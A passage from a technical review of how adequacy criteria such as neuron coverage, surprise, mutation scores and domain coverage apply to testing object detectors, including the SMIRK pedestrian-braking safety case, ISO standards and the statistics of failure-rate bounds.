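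Combining the object features into one list per image avoids this limit but brings back the problem with pooling. *Entropy-based Active Learning for Object Detection with Progressive Diversity Constraint* (2022) describes an existing method that pools detection features across the image. According to the paper, earlier selection methods pick redundant images because they ignore how individual objects relate to others across the whole collection.

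### When a mutant of a detector is killed

*New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (2025) lists several rules for deciding when a test suite kills a mutant of a classifier. The detector versions in this table are direct analogies of those rules, and the last column follows from the definitions.

| Rule for a classifier | Version for a detector | Problem |
|---|---|---|
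| Accuracy changes significantly | mAP changes significantly | The average can hide a serious local loss |
| One input becomes wrong | One object becomes wrong | A large suite may kill almost every mutant |
| One input of a class becomes wrong, counted by class | One object of a class becomes wrong, counted by class | Common classes are easier to kill |
| Any output changes | Any box changes | Moving a box by a fraction of a pixel is enough |

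Because mAP is an average over classes, a large drop in one class may barely change it. If average precision for pedestrians falls by 10 percentage points and the other 79 classes stay the same, mAP falls by only 0.125 points. A tester should at least check each class separately.

*DeepMutation* (2018) uses only test inputs that the original model handles correctly. If a detector must get every object in an image right, an image with four pedestrians is excluded when the detector finds only two of them at a threshold of 0.5. The two it found are then excluded as well, although a mutant could be revealed by its failure to detect one of them.

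*UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mutation scores designed for detectors. It creates mutants by randomly switching off neurons while the detector runs, then compares each mutant's boxes with the original model's. Two boxes match if they have the same class and an IoU above 0.5. An original box without a match is a miss, and a mutant box without a match is a ghost.

Suppose the original returns four boxes, and the mutant matches three of them and adds two others. The miss score is 1/4, because one of the four original boxes is gone. The ghost score is 2/6, because two of the six distinct detections are new. The combined score is 3/6. A separate score averages 1 − IoU over the three matched pairs, so IoUs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.2.

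These scores count any change from the original model's output, even when the change is a correction. If a mutant finds a pedestrian that the original missed, the new box counts as a ghost, and if it stops reporting the lamp post, that counts as a miss. Lu and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only the tests that the original model passes, but this again requires a rule for when an image with several objects passes.

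The image-level score counts a mutant as killed if at least one image shows misses or ghosts significantly often over repeated runs. For the face detector YuNet, this score was 1.000 for all three test suites, so it could not distinguish them. The object-level miss score did, at 0.499 for the suite of images with one to three faces, 0.320 for four to nine, and 0.192 for ten or more.

However, the ranking of the suites depends on whether the tester wants the share of boxes lost or the number lost per image. At those rates, an image with ten detected faces would lose about 1.9 of them, while an image with three would lose about 1.5, so the suite with the fewest faces per image isn't necessarily the best.

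The reported IoU scores also need checking, because one of them is 0.580. The score is the average of 1 − IoU over matching boxes, and a match requires an IoU above 0.5, so the score must be below 0.5. The calculation probably included boxes that did not match.

### Errors after the network has finished

Non-maximum suppression runs after the network and has no neurons. Suppose two people stand close together and their correct boxes are the same height, 100 pixels wide, and offset only horizontally, by 25 pixels. The boxes have an IoU of 0.6, so a detector with a suppression limit of 0.5 deletes the less confident box and misses a person. With a limit of 0.7, it keeps both.

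The network's activations are identical in the two cases, so neuron coverage, surprise adequacy and NLC are also identical if the tester computes them on the whole image. A criterion based only on the input images would not change either. Mutation scores that compare the final boxes include the effect of suppression, but mutants made by altering the network do not test whether the team chose a sensible limit. A tester could add mutants with different limits, which would require no training.

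Ordinary code coverage is also of little help here. Almost any image produces duplicate boxes, so a single test is likely to run the line that deletes them. A more useful target is a pair of labelled objects of the same class whose boxes overlap by more than the suppression limit. A suite without such a pair does not test whether the detector can report both objects. The tester can count these pairs from the labels without running the model.

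### Detectors built on transformers

Some newer detectors don't use non-maximum suppression. The best-known, the Detection Transformer (DETR), has a fixed set of object queries, which are learned vectors. These queries collect information from the image, and the model then turns each one into a detection result (*A Survey of Visual Transformers*, 2021). During training, each labelled object is assigned to a different query (*Not All Attention Is Equal*, 2026), so the model learns not to report duplicates.

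This makes it easier to define an activation trace for each object, because the tester can use the numbers belonging to its query. Counting the queries as neurons makes less sense. If a model has 100 queries and an image has seven objects, about 93 queries should predict no object. *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images* (Zou, Zhang and Wijaya, 2023) also found that DETR depends heavily on one main query when it makes a prediction. A score that gives every query equal weight would not reflect this imbalance.

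Transformers also calculate attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to a result. Guo and colleagues describe MNCOVER, a criterion for language models that covers both word representations and the attention weights between pairs of words. An equivalent for DETR could cover the weights between queries and image positions. With 100 queries and a 20 × 15 grid, one attention map would have 30,000 weights. Moving the same person across the image could raise the score, as it could when counting every position in a convolutional layer.

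Missed objects remain a problem because when DETR misses a pedestrian, many of its queries predict "no object", and the output does not show which of them should have detected the pedestrian.

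## What has been measured on detectors and other large vision models

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested whether neuron coverage helps find and repair a detector's weaknesses, and believed they were the first to study this for object detection. They trained a baseline YOLOv3 detector on 10,000 images from CrowdHuman, a dataset of people in crowded indoor and outdoor scenes. They used another 5,000 images for finding bugs and 4,370 for testing.

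### Retraining a person detector on its own bugs

Pavlitskaya and colleagues altered images with natural and adversarial mutations. The natural mutations changed properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, then flipped, shifted, rescaled and cropped the image. The team ran these for three rounds of 1,000 images, then for five more rounds on the images that had already produced a bug, which they expected to expose further errors. For the adversarial mutations, they ran three rounds of 500 images using Daedalus, an attack that makes non-maximum suppression fail, so that the detector reports a dense mass of false boxes.

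An altered image counted as a bug if its mAP fell below 0.6 times the original's, or 0.3 times in a stricter version. For some models, the altered image also had to raise coverage, measured with neuron coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, or the last two together. For each kind of mutation, they retrained eight models on bugs that met a coverage condition and two on bugs chosen by mAP alone. The table shows the average gain in mAP as a percentage of the baseline's mAP.

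| Mutations used to find bugs | Test images | With a coverage condition | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | clean | 26.29 | 25.93 |
| Natural | corrupted | 36.71 | 39.34 |
| Natural | adversarial | 60.25 | 63.46 |
| Adversarial | clean | 26.35 | 27.16 |
| Adversarial | corrupted | 35.93 | 36.38 |
| Adversarial | adversarial | 63.50 | 67.19 |

Requiring higher coverage gave a smaller gain in five of the six comparisons, but the differences were small. The baseline's mAP on adversarial images was 28.71%, so relative gains of 60.25% and 63.46% correspond to mAPs of about 46.0% and 46.9%.

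They are also well within the variation between single models. The two natural-mutation models without a coverage condition gained 58.34% and 68.58% on adversarial images, although they differed only in the mAP limit and the randomness of training. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that the coverage condition helps, but it does not show that the condition does harm. Plain neuron coverage looked worse than the other measures. After natural mutations, its two models had the smallest gains of all ten on both adversarial and corrupted images.

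The amount of training data may explain part of these results. A coverage condition can only reduce the number of bugs found in a given sample, so the models with that condition probably had fewer new images to learn from. All the new images came from the 5,000 that the baseline had never seen, so some of the gain, especially the 26% on clean images, may come from having more data. Retraining a model on random images from the same 5,000 would have shown how much.

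The study covers one detector, one dataset, one class of object and three coverage measures. It tests coverage only as a way to select images for retraining, so it doesn't show whether, of two test suites of equal size, the one with higher coverage reveals more people the detector misses.

### Coverage of clean, corrupted and adversarial images

Pavlitskaya and colleagues also measured the baseline's neuron coverage on three equally sized test sets. The corrupted set contains the same scenes with image damage such as blur or noise, and its mAP is averaged over the corruptions. All figures are percentages.

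| Test set | mAP | Coverage, threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.45 | 64.81 | 56.44 | 2.55 |
| Corrupted | 25.32 | 63.66 | 56.10 | 2.49 |
| Adversarial | 28.71 | 69.27 | 57.04 | 3.38 |

The detector did far worse on the corrupted images than on the clean ones, yet neuron coverage was slightly lower on the corrupted images at all three thresholds. On the adversarial images, mAP fell by a similar amount but coverage rose. A tester who used neuron coverage to pick the more demanding set would have chosen the clean images over the corrupted ones.

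Blurring the photographs hardly changed neuron coverage in this experiment. That is reasonable if coverage measures the variety of scenes, because a blurred photograph shows the same people in the same places. But a detector that works outdoors has to cope with poor images as well as varied scenes.

The threshold affected coverage far more than the images did. Under a 50% coverage requirement, all three sets would pass at a threshold of 0.5 and fail at 0.75.

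### Surprise in road-scene segmentation

The closest evidence on surprise adequacy is the segmentation study *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*. It used a model from Hyundai Motor Company, with 16,549 training images and 2,186 test images from fisheye cameras on a car. Three of its four authors had invented surprise adequacy, the fourth worked at Hyundai, and Hyundai partly funded the work.

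The researchers gave each pixel its own activation trace. For every class, they sampled 10,000 traces from the training data. For each new image, they calculated the surprise of 1,000 pixels from each predicted class and averaged it to get one value per class. They compared this value with the IoU between the predicted and labelled areas of that class. The table shows the rank correlations for the Mahalanobis version of surprise.

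| Class or group | Test images containing it | Correlation between surprise and IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 2,186 | −0.72 |
| Road markers | 1,022 | −0.61 |
| Vehicles | 972 | −0.56 |
| Lanes | 2,169 | −0.46 |
| Area outside the road | 1,058 | −0.22 |

The correlation was negative in every group and weakest for the area outside the road, which has no consistent appearance. The likelihood-based version gave similar correlations but processed 249 pixels a second, compared with about 55,000 for the Mahalanobis version.

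These correlations are fairly strong for a real driving model, but they may partly reflect how much each image contains. The most surprising images had complex shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night, while the least surprising showed mostly empty road. Counting the predicted vehicles might have ranked the images almost as well, but the study does not include that comparison.

Ranking images by surprise could greatly reduce the cost of labelling, which the researchers estimated at roughly $300 to $600 per second of video for segmentation at Google Cloud's public prices. In a simulation, they left up to half of the test images unlabelled, starting with the least surprising. Fewer than 5% of the skipped images had an IoU below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markers.

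For vehicles, half of the 972 images is 486, so up to 24 images with badly segmented vehicles could go unnoticed. This may be acceptable for a quick estimate of average accuracy, but it is harder to accept in a final safety test, because the skipped errors were not detected using surprise. More errors go unnoticed if the team sets an IoU limit stricter than 0.5.

A completely missed car could be one of those errors. If the model labels all of a distant car's pixels as road, the image may have no predicted vehicle pixels and therefore no surprise value for vehicles. The car's pixels would count towards the surprise value for road, which is averaged over 1,000 sampled pixels, so they could easily have little effect on it.

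The researchers also tested whether surprising images are better for retraining. They added images containing vehicles to a base set of 16,750, choosing them at random or from the 30% with the highest or lowest surprise. The base model had an IoU of 0.383 for vehicle bodies. The retrained models had the following IoUs.

| Images added | High surprise | Low surprise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,675 | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.425 |
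| 3,375 | 0.425 | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| 5,025 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.442 |

Adding images chosen by any of the methods improved the model, which is the clearest result. Each method was best once. The researchers suggest that high-surprise images help most when a team can add only a few, but their evidence is a lead of 0.002 over low-surprise images, with one training run for each value.

*Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022) reports that a team at another company, the camera maker Axis Communications, compared surprise adequacy with several other measures and chose one of the others, partly because the surprise calculations did not scale to its data. The faster Mahalanobis version and sampling both reduce this problem, but Hyundai's results show that a team that uses sampling must still decide how to combine pixels or objects into one value per image.

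### Metamorphic testing of detectors

Much of the testing research on detectors uses metamorphic testing, which checks that a known change to the image affects the output as expected. For example, pasting a parked car into an empty part of a street photograph should not make the detector stop detecting a cyclist elsewhere in the picture. The tester can check this without labels by comparing the detector's outputs for the original and edited images.

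Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, built MetaOD, a tool that cuts objects out of some photographs and pastes them into others without covering anything already there. It ignores the detector's result for the pasted object and treats any other significant change in its output as a failure.

Wang and Su tested commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft and four publicly available models, using 500 COCO images as backgrounds. Of 292,206 generated images, 38,345 (about 13%) caused a failure, and the rate for individual detectors ranged from 10.5% to 15.6%. When they checked failures by hand, they found missed objects and boxes where there was no object, but no wrong classes or badly placed boxes. Most of the adapted criteria do not register missed objects well.

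The 13% comes from images concentrated where failures are likely, so it is not a failure rate for ordinary photographs. When an inserted object caused a failure, MetaOD moved it closer to the other objects and tested again. The method also treats the detector's output before the insertion as the correct answer. A test therefore passes if the detector misses a pedestrian both before and after the insertion, and fails if the detector finds the pedestrian only afterwards, even though that is an improvement.

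Wang and Su then retrained a detector for driving scenes. Its mAP was 10.5% after training with 900 additional images that had caused failures, 9.3% after further training on only the original images, and 8.6% after training with 900 additional generated images that had not been checked for failures. This suggests that finding failures first was useful, but the evaluation used only 100 images and the detector was very inaccurate in all three cases.

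Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues later showed in *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models* that such repairs can cause new failures. They inserted objects into COCO images and tested a version of YOLO that estimates its own uncertainty, which failed 14.2% of the tests. Retraining it on images with three objects inserted where failures had occurred reduced the failure rate to 10.3%, the best result in the comparison, but about 26% of the tested objects failed more often than before. Retraining on images with objects inserted at random positions was much less effective, with failure rates between 13.1% and 16.5%.

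Objects with low uncertainty also failed more often than objects with high uncertainty and similar detection scores. A team that labelled only the most uncertain detections could therefore miss many of these weaknesses. The experiment included only objects that the model already detected well, so uncertainty may still help find objects that the model barely detects.

Tian and colleagues used metamorphic testing to look for detections that were correct for the wrong reason, which an ordinary accuracy test would count as successes. They replaced the background while keeping the object, which should leave the detection largely unchanged. They also removed the object while keeping the background, which should make the detection disappear. Across ten detectors, they judged that more than 8.5% of correct detections relied on features outside the object.

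None of these methods measures adequacy. MetaOD can report thousands of failures from 500 backgrounds, but the failure count does not show whether 500 backgrounds are enough or whether they include any night scenes. The count also rises with the number of images the tool generates.

The failures could still help evaluate adequacy criteria. Researchers could build many suites with the same number of background images and objects, calculate a criterion on each, and check whether suites with higher scores produce more metamorphic failures. This would require no new labels but, like the method itself, would not reveal errors on objects that the detector always misses.

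### Test generators from MNIST to ImageNet

Results from small images can also fail to carry over to large images, even when the task is still classification. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared four tools that create test images. DeepHunter is guided by coverage, DeepFault targets neurons that it associates with errors, AdvGAN trains a network to produce adversarial changes, and SinVAD searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder.

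They ran each tool on 1,000 correctly classified images from each of three datasets. The models were LeNet-5 for MNIST, VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and the larger EfficientNetB3 for ImageNet. The detection rate is the share of starting images for which the tool produced at least one misclassified version.

| Tool | Detection rate, MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Seconds per image, MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
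|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% | 72.0% | 34.0% | 2.2 | 46.3 | 1,080 |
| DeepFault | 1.0% | 90.0% | 42.6% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 743 |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 15.6 | 25.2 | 60 |
| SinVAD | 89.0% | 52.3% | 100% | 57.6 | 87.0 | 540 |

SinVAD's 100% on ImageNet is misleading because the tool produced invalid images, including black ones. If SinVAD is excluded, the ranking on ImageNet is the exact reverse of the ranking on MNIST, where AdvGAN was best and DeepFault was worst.

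This experiment changes both the model and the dataset, so image size may not be the only cause. Software design also contributed. DeepHunter's method of recording neuron outputs did not work on EfficientNetB3 until Mzoughi and colleagues modified it, and they could not adapt SinVAD's autoencoder to ImageNet.

The coverage-guided testing tool DeepHunter took 18 minutes per image on ImageNet, about 500 times as long as on MNIST. At that rate, processing a test set the size of CrowdHuman's would take almost 55 days on the same hardware. A detector could take even longer, because a typical COCO image has more than three times as many pixels as the 300 × 300 images in this experiment. However, the experiment included no detectors, and running time would depend on the model and on which layers the tool monitors.

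### Recent work on detectors and other models

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 apply adequacy criteria to detectors. The main exception is the set of mutation scores that Lu and colleagues designed for detectors. *TigAug* (2025) tests traffic light detectors on images created by data augmentation, but it does not use a criterion to judge the test suite.

Much of the other recent work still uses classifiers, including the coverage measurements by Li and colleagues, and some has moved to language models. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) repeats earlier experiments on choosing test inputs, this time using language models for code as the models under test. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) examines which neuron coverage criteria are practical for language models.

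Its comparison of computing requirements is also relevant to detectors. The computation for sign-sign coverage, the criterion modelled on MC/DC, grows with the square of the number of tests and the square of the number of neurons, so doubling both would make it take about 16 times as long. This is manageable for a small digit classifier, but probably not for a detector with a million neurons and thousands of test images.

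Researchers also disagree about whether surprise helps find faults in classifiers. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), a paper on deciding which inputs to label first, cites earlier studies as showing that surprise does not correlate with fault detection, where a fault means a misclassified input. Yet Zhang and colleagues found far more misclassified inputs by picking the most surprising ones than by picking at random. The conflict may come from differences in the model, layer or version of surprise used, all of which affect the results. A team therefore can't assume surprise will work on a detector just because it worked on one classifier.

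The table compares the main findings for each family of criteria. It also includes test selection by uncertainty because this is an alternative to surprise for choosing images to label.

| Criterion family | Finding on classifiers | Finding on detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Counting neurons | Weak and inconsistent link to failures | No benefit in choosing retraining images for one person detector; coverage barely changed on corrupted images |
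| Surprise | Often finds misclassified images; little evidence that surprise coverage ranks whole suites correctly | None found in a limited search; in road-scene segmentation, more surprising images had lower IoU |
| Neural coverage (NLC) | Disputed, because adding tests can lower the score and the assumed ranking of suites is doubtful | None found in a limited search |
| Input distribution coverage and geometric diversity | Weak but consistent link between geometric diversity and clustered faults; little evidence on faults for input distribution coverage | None found in a limited search |
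| Mutation score | Best predictor of fault detection in *TEASMA*, with a separate curve for each model | For one face detector, object-level scores distinguished suites but image-level scores did not |
| Test selection by uncertainty | DeepGini found almost four times as many failures as random selection | None found in a limited search; in metamorphic tests, objects with low uncertainty failed more often |

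## What deployment asks of an adequacy criterion

A developer who wants to put a detector into a vehicle has to argue, roughly, that the detector misses dangerous objects rarely enough within stated conditions. A test suite supports that claim only if it covers those conditions, contains the objects that matter, and is large enough to justify the claimed miss rate.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar finds an object on a collision course, a YOLOv5 detector checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. An autoencoder then rejects images that do not resemble the training data.

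The argument starts from two hazards. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake for something else. A missed pedestrian is more likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. When the car brakes for no reason, the driver can do almost nothing. Borg and colleagues turned these hazards into numerical targets for objects that the car would hit within 4 seconds, including the following:

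- The detector misses pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 metres.
- It reports at most one false box per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, taken a tenth of a second apart, it misses no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once.

A 7% miss rate would be alarming if braking depended on a single image. If misses were independent, the detector would miss the same pedestrian in five consecutive images only about once in 600,000 sequences. But whatever hides a pedestrian in one image usually hides them in the next, so the safety case needs the separate target for sequences.

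### Coverage of the operational design domain

The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which developers design a system, such as road type, weather and time of day. SMIRK's domain is deliberately limited to single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, with a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

To measure coverage of a domain, a team names the conditions that vary, divides each into a few classes, and counts the combinations that its tests include. Borg and colleagues used six conditions for their pedestrian tests:

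| Condition | Classes |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian's starting point | left, centre or right of the road |
| Distance from the car | under 25 m, 25 to 50 m, over 50 m |
| Appearance | six figures, including a child and a road worker |
| Pedestrian's speed | standing, slow, fast |
| Direction of movement | five angles, from straight towards the car to straight away from it |
| Car's speed | slow, medium, fast |

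These classes form 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 2,430 combinations. Running them all takes time even in a simulator, so Borg and colleagues aimed to cover every pair of classes, using the same counting method as input distribution coverage. They report that 25 scenarios achieve this, but at least 30 are needed, because six appearances and five directions alone form 30 pairs and each scenario covers only one of them. The scenarios they list cover 21 of these pairs, and no scenario shows a child moving straight towards the car.

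Anyone can find this gap by reading the list, and the team can fix it by adding a scenario.

Counting combinations treats them all as equally important. A team can instead weight each condition by exposure, meaning how often the system will meet it, and by the harm that a miss would cause. Suppose a pedestrian detector has the following miss rates:

| Condition | Share of pedestrian encounters | Miss rate | Share of all misses |
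|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Dry night | 8% | 2% | 36% |
| Rainy night | 2% | 10% | 44% |

Weighting conditions by exposure alone can make a poor test suite look almost complete. A suite without rainy nights covers two of the three conditions and 98% of encounters, but it omits the condition that accounts for 44% of the misses. If a miss on a rainy night is also twice as likely to be fatal, that condition accounts for 62% of the expected deaths.

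The team should also test rare conditions more often than they occur. Out of 1,000 encounters drawn in proportion to exposure, only 20 would be on rainy nights, which is too few to measure a miss rate. The team can instead test several hundred encounters in each condition, then weight each condition's miss rate by its share of exposure to get the overall rate, which is 0.45% in this example.

Borg and colleagues considered harm when they chose the mix of pedestrians in their data. In Sweden, people under 20 account for 27% of pedestrian accidents but 12% of the fatal ones. They make up 12.5% of the SMIRK data, which broadly follows the distribution of fatal accidents. A dataset modelled on all accidents would contain about twice as many people under 20. The right mix depends on which harm the developer wants to prevent, which can't be determined from a coverage formula.

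### Averages and the conditions they hide

Engineers from a separate company ran SMIRK's final tests on 208,884 images that had not been used to develop the detector. Borg and colleagues reported results for the whole set and for selected parts of it. The table shows how many images contained a missed pedestrian, first for the detector alone and then with the autoencoder.

| Part of the test set | Images | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the autoencoder |
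|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 m | 92,592 | 165 (0.2%) | 2,927 (3.2%) |
| Pedestrian touching the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 (16%) | 226 (22%) |
| Male road worker | 69,292 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Woman in business clothes | 69,291 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |

The complete system meets the 7% target within 50 metres, but it misses 22% of pedestrians at the edge of the image. Images with pedestrians there make up only 0.5% of the set, so they barely affect the average. On a real road, such cases would include people stepping into view just in front of the car. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements, although one requirement is that the detector must perform as required in every situation within the domain.

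The autoencoder reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. But it also added 2,762 missed pedestrians over the whole set, and 92% of these were images of the road worker. The training data contained no road workers, so the autoencoder apparently treated him as unfamiliar. Input distribution coverage filters test images in a similar way, and might have removed him from the test suite, so that these misses would not have been counted.

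The target for sequences is also inconsistent. As written, it allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. The detector alone failed in 0.13% of sequences. With the autoencoder, it failed in 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit.

None of these problems would show up in a coverage score for the whole suite. The team had to name the conditions and calculate the miss rate for each.

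### What the safety standards require of test data

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover most of this for road vehicles. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, including random and systematic hardware faults, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example when a camera system doesn't recognise a pedestrian in glare. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to artificial intelligence.

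| Document | What it requires of tests or test data |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Sets general rules for functional safety and does not explicitly mention neural networks |
| ISO 21448 | Requires tests of known hazardous scenarios, a search for unknown ones, and data that approximate the real world |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Recommends deriving safety requirements partly from a definition of the input space, and defines verification as objective evidence that the system meets its requirements |

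*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compares these and other standards and finds that ISO/PAS 8800 gives the fullest guidance on machine learning, including recommendations for robustness testing and data augmentation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) says developers should also derive requirements from weaknesses they discover while the system is in use. The list of conditions to test should therefore grow after release.

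The standards leave much of the method to the developer. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that ISO 21448 and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, provide a framework for defining and measuring coverage. But Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, object that ISO 21448 gives no practical guidance on collecting data that approximate the real world. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) fills part of this gap with methods from ordinary software testing. Testers divide the data into classes whose members they expect the system to treat alike, and add cases at the boundaries between classes. For SMIRK, that would mean placing pedestrians at almost exactly 25 and 50 metres.

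Developers must also work out the acceptable miss rate themselves. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI component. The paper argues that this has not happened for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's accuracy target of 93% from an example in a guide to machine learning safety cases, then checked in the simulator that it was good enough.

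Borg and colleagues list the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) among the bodies preparing guidance on machine learning.

None of these descriptions mentions neuron-based coverage, though that doesn't prove the standards or EASA's guidance exclude it. A developer who hopes to use it as evidence should check the current wording with an assessor. Coverage of named conditions is much more clearly relevant, because it follows directly from the definition of the input space.

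### How many tests a low failure rate needs

Suppose a detector fails in a share *p* of encounters, and a team tests it on *n* independent encounters drawn from the conditions of use. The probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, the team sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

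To support a bound of 1 in 10,000, the team therefore needs about 30,000 independent encounters without a failure. One failure among the 30,000 raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the team would then need roughly 47,000 encounters in total to restore the original bound.

Images from the same video are not independent. At ten images a second, 50 minutes of video contains 30,000 images. If each pedestrian stays in view for five seconds, the video shows at most 600 encounters. A test with no failures then supports an upper bound of only 1 in 200 on the failure rate per encounter.

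The same problem affects SMIRK's test set, whose roughly 203,000 pedestrian images come from 1,848 simulated scenarios. If the detector had missed no pedestrians, treating every image as an independent test would give an upper bound on its miss rate of about 1 in 68,000, while treating every scenario as one would give about 1 in 600. The scenarios aren't independent either, since they all use the same three human figures in the same landscape.

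Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 tests with no failures, so doing this separately for each of SMIRK's 2,430 combinations of conditions would take about 729,000 tests. A team therefore has to group conditions or accept weaker evidence for the less dangerous ones.

Targets for whole vehicles are far stricter. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites a limit of one failure in 100 million driving hours. Showing by testing alone that a vehicle meets this limit would take about 300 million hours of driving without a failure, or some 34,000 years. A detector may not need as strict a target if radar or another sensor can catch its misses, but only if the two don't tend to fail together.

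Adequacy scores don't reduce these numbers. A suite of 500 images counts as 500 tests however good its coverage, and the calculation requires the tests to be a random sample of what the system will meet. If a team builds a suite to cover rare conditions, the sample isn't random, and the team must reweight the results by exposure. If the team picked the images because they were surprising or likely to fail, there may be no simple way to reweight the results.

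### Why coverage of neurons is not coverage of the world

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that random samples of images are almost never available. Most datasets are closer to quota samples, in which the collector decides how many images of each kind to include and then takes whatever is easy to find. If sunny images are easier to collect than dark ones, and the model also does better on sunny images, the measured accuracy will be too high.

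They support this with a formula for the expected squared error of an accuracy estimate:

E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here *N* is the number of images the model could meet, *n* is the number tested, and σ² is the variance of the model's accuracy over all possible images. The correlation ρ measures whether images the model gets right are more likely to enter the test set. If ρ is 0.1 and the team tests half of all possible images, the typical error is about 5 percentage points, no better than with a random sample of 100 images. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that to get within 5 points, a developer would have to test at least half of all possible images, and testing that many is impossible.

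That conclusion goes too far. By their own formula, the correlation can't exceed about √(n/N) when the sample is a small part of the total. For a billion images out of 10²⁰, the limit is about 0.000003, so a correlation of 0.1 is impossible. The actual error depends on how biased the collection is and may be small. But they are right that a developer cannot measure the bias from the test set itself, and that collecting more images in the same way does not remove it.

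They also describe a case in which a nearly random sample is possible. A hospital can test a model on every X-ray it takes in a year, and the result applies to that hospital as long as its X-rays don't change much. The equivalent for a detector would be to record every encounter a test fleet has with pedestrians within the operational design domain and label a random selection. The result would apply only to the places and seasons in which the fleet had driven.

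One objection to neuron coverage is that a test set can score highly even if it has the same gaps as the training set. A high score means only that the tests activate many of the features the model learned in training. A pedestrian detector trained only in daylight may have learned nothing specific to darkness, so a daylight test suite could activate nearly all its neurons.

This argument applies to any criterion that takes its targets from the model or the training data, including surprise coverage, input distribution coverage and DeepCrime's mutation score. Better formulas would not solve the problem, because information about the missing conditions has to come from outside the model.

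Internal criteria may still be useful as a supplement, because a list of named conditions can be incomplete. Suppose a team has covered every combination of weather, light and distance on its list, but nobody thought of people carrying large umbrellas. Such images might produce unusual activations, and a high surprise value could lead the team to add umbrellas to the list. The team would investigate unusual images and low scores on these criteria, but would not treat high scores as evidence of safety.

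Little evidence supports this use. The road-scene study at Hyundai found that segmentation tended to be worse on more surprising images, but nobody seems to have tested whether measuring surprise identifies conditions missing from a team's list.

### Testing organised around known defects

Sahu and Carlan combine both kinds of criteria in a method they call defect-based testing. They define an adequate test set as one that uncovers defects in every class that the developers consider critical to safety. The method has four steps:

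1. Choose a measure of data quality and identify the kind of defect it addresses, such as poor performance in unlisted weather.
2. Calculate the measure, and add test data if it falls short of the target.
3. Run the model on the new data. If performance drops, the new data have exposed a weakness.
4. Repeat the process with another measure that addresses a different kind of defect.

Sahu and Carlan measured label-pair coverage for a model that marks railway tracks in images. The test images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs, or 99.7%. But the weather labels included only sun, rain and cloud, so the lack of fog images didn't lower the score. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the images, the average IoU fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

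In a second case, they used neuron activation patterns as one of several measures for a model that recognises stop signs. The model missed 3.3% of the signs in the original test set and 98.3% on artificial images designed to produce the missing activation patterns. The 98.3% result is hard to interpret because the images might not resemble anything a camera would record. Artificial snow raised the miss rate to 32.6%, which is more useful to a developer because the car will encounter snow.

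The method is good at finding weaknesses, but step 3 favours difficult data, so the miss rate on the resulting test set does not estimate the miss rate on the road. Both case studies were also small, and neither model was an object detector.

### Criteria for whole driving scenarios

A car can hit a pedestrian even when its detector works perfectly. In all 25 of SMIRK's pedestrian scenarios, the system recognised the pedestrian and started braking at the first opportunity, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. Conversely, Borg and colleagues show detections that count as errors because the box is too large or too small, although braking would have been the right response.

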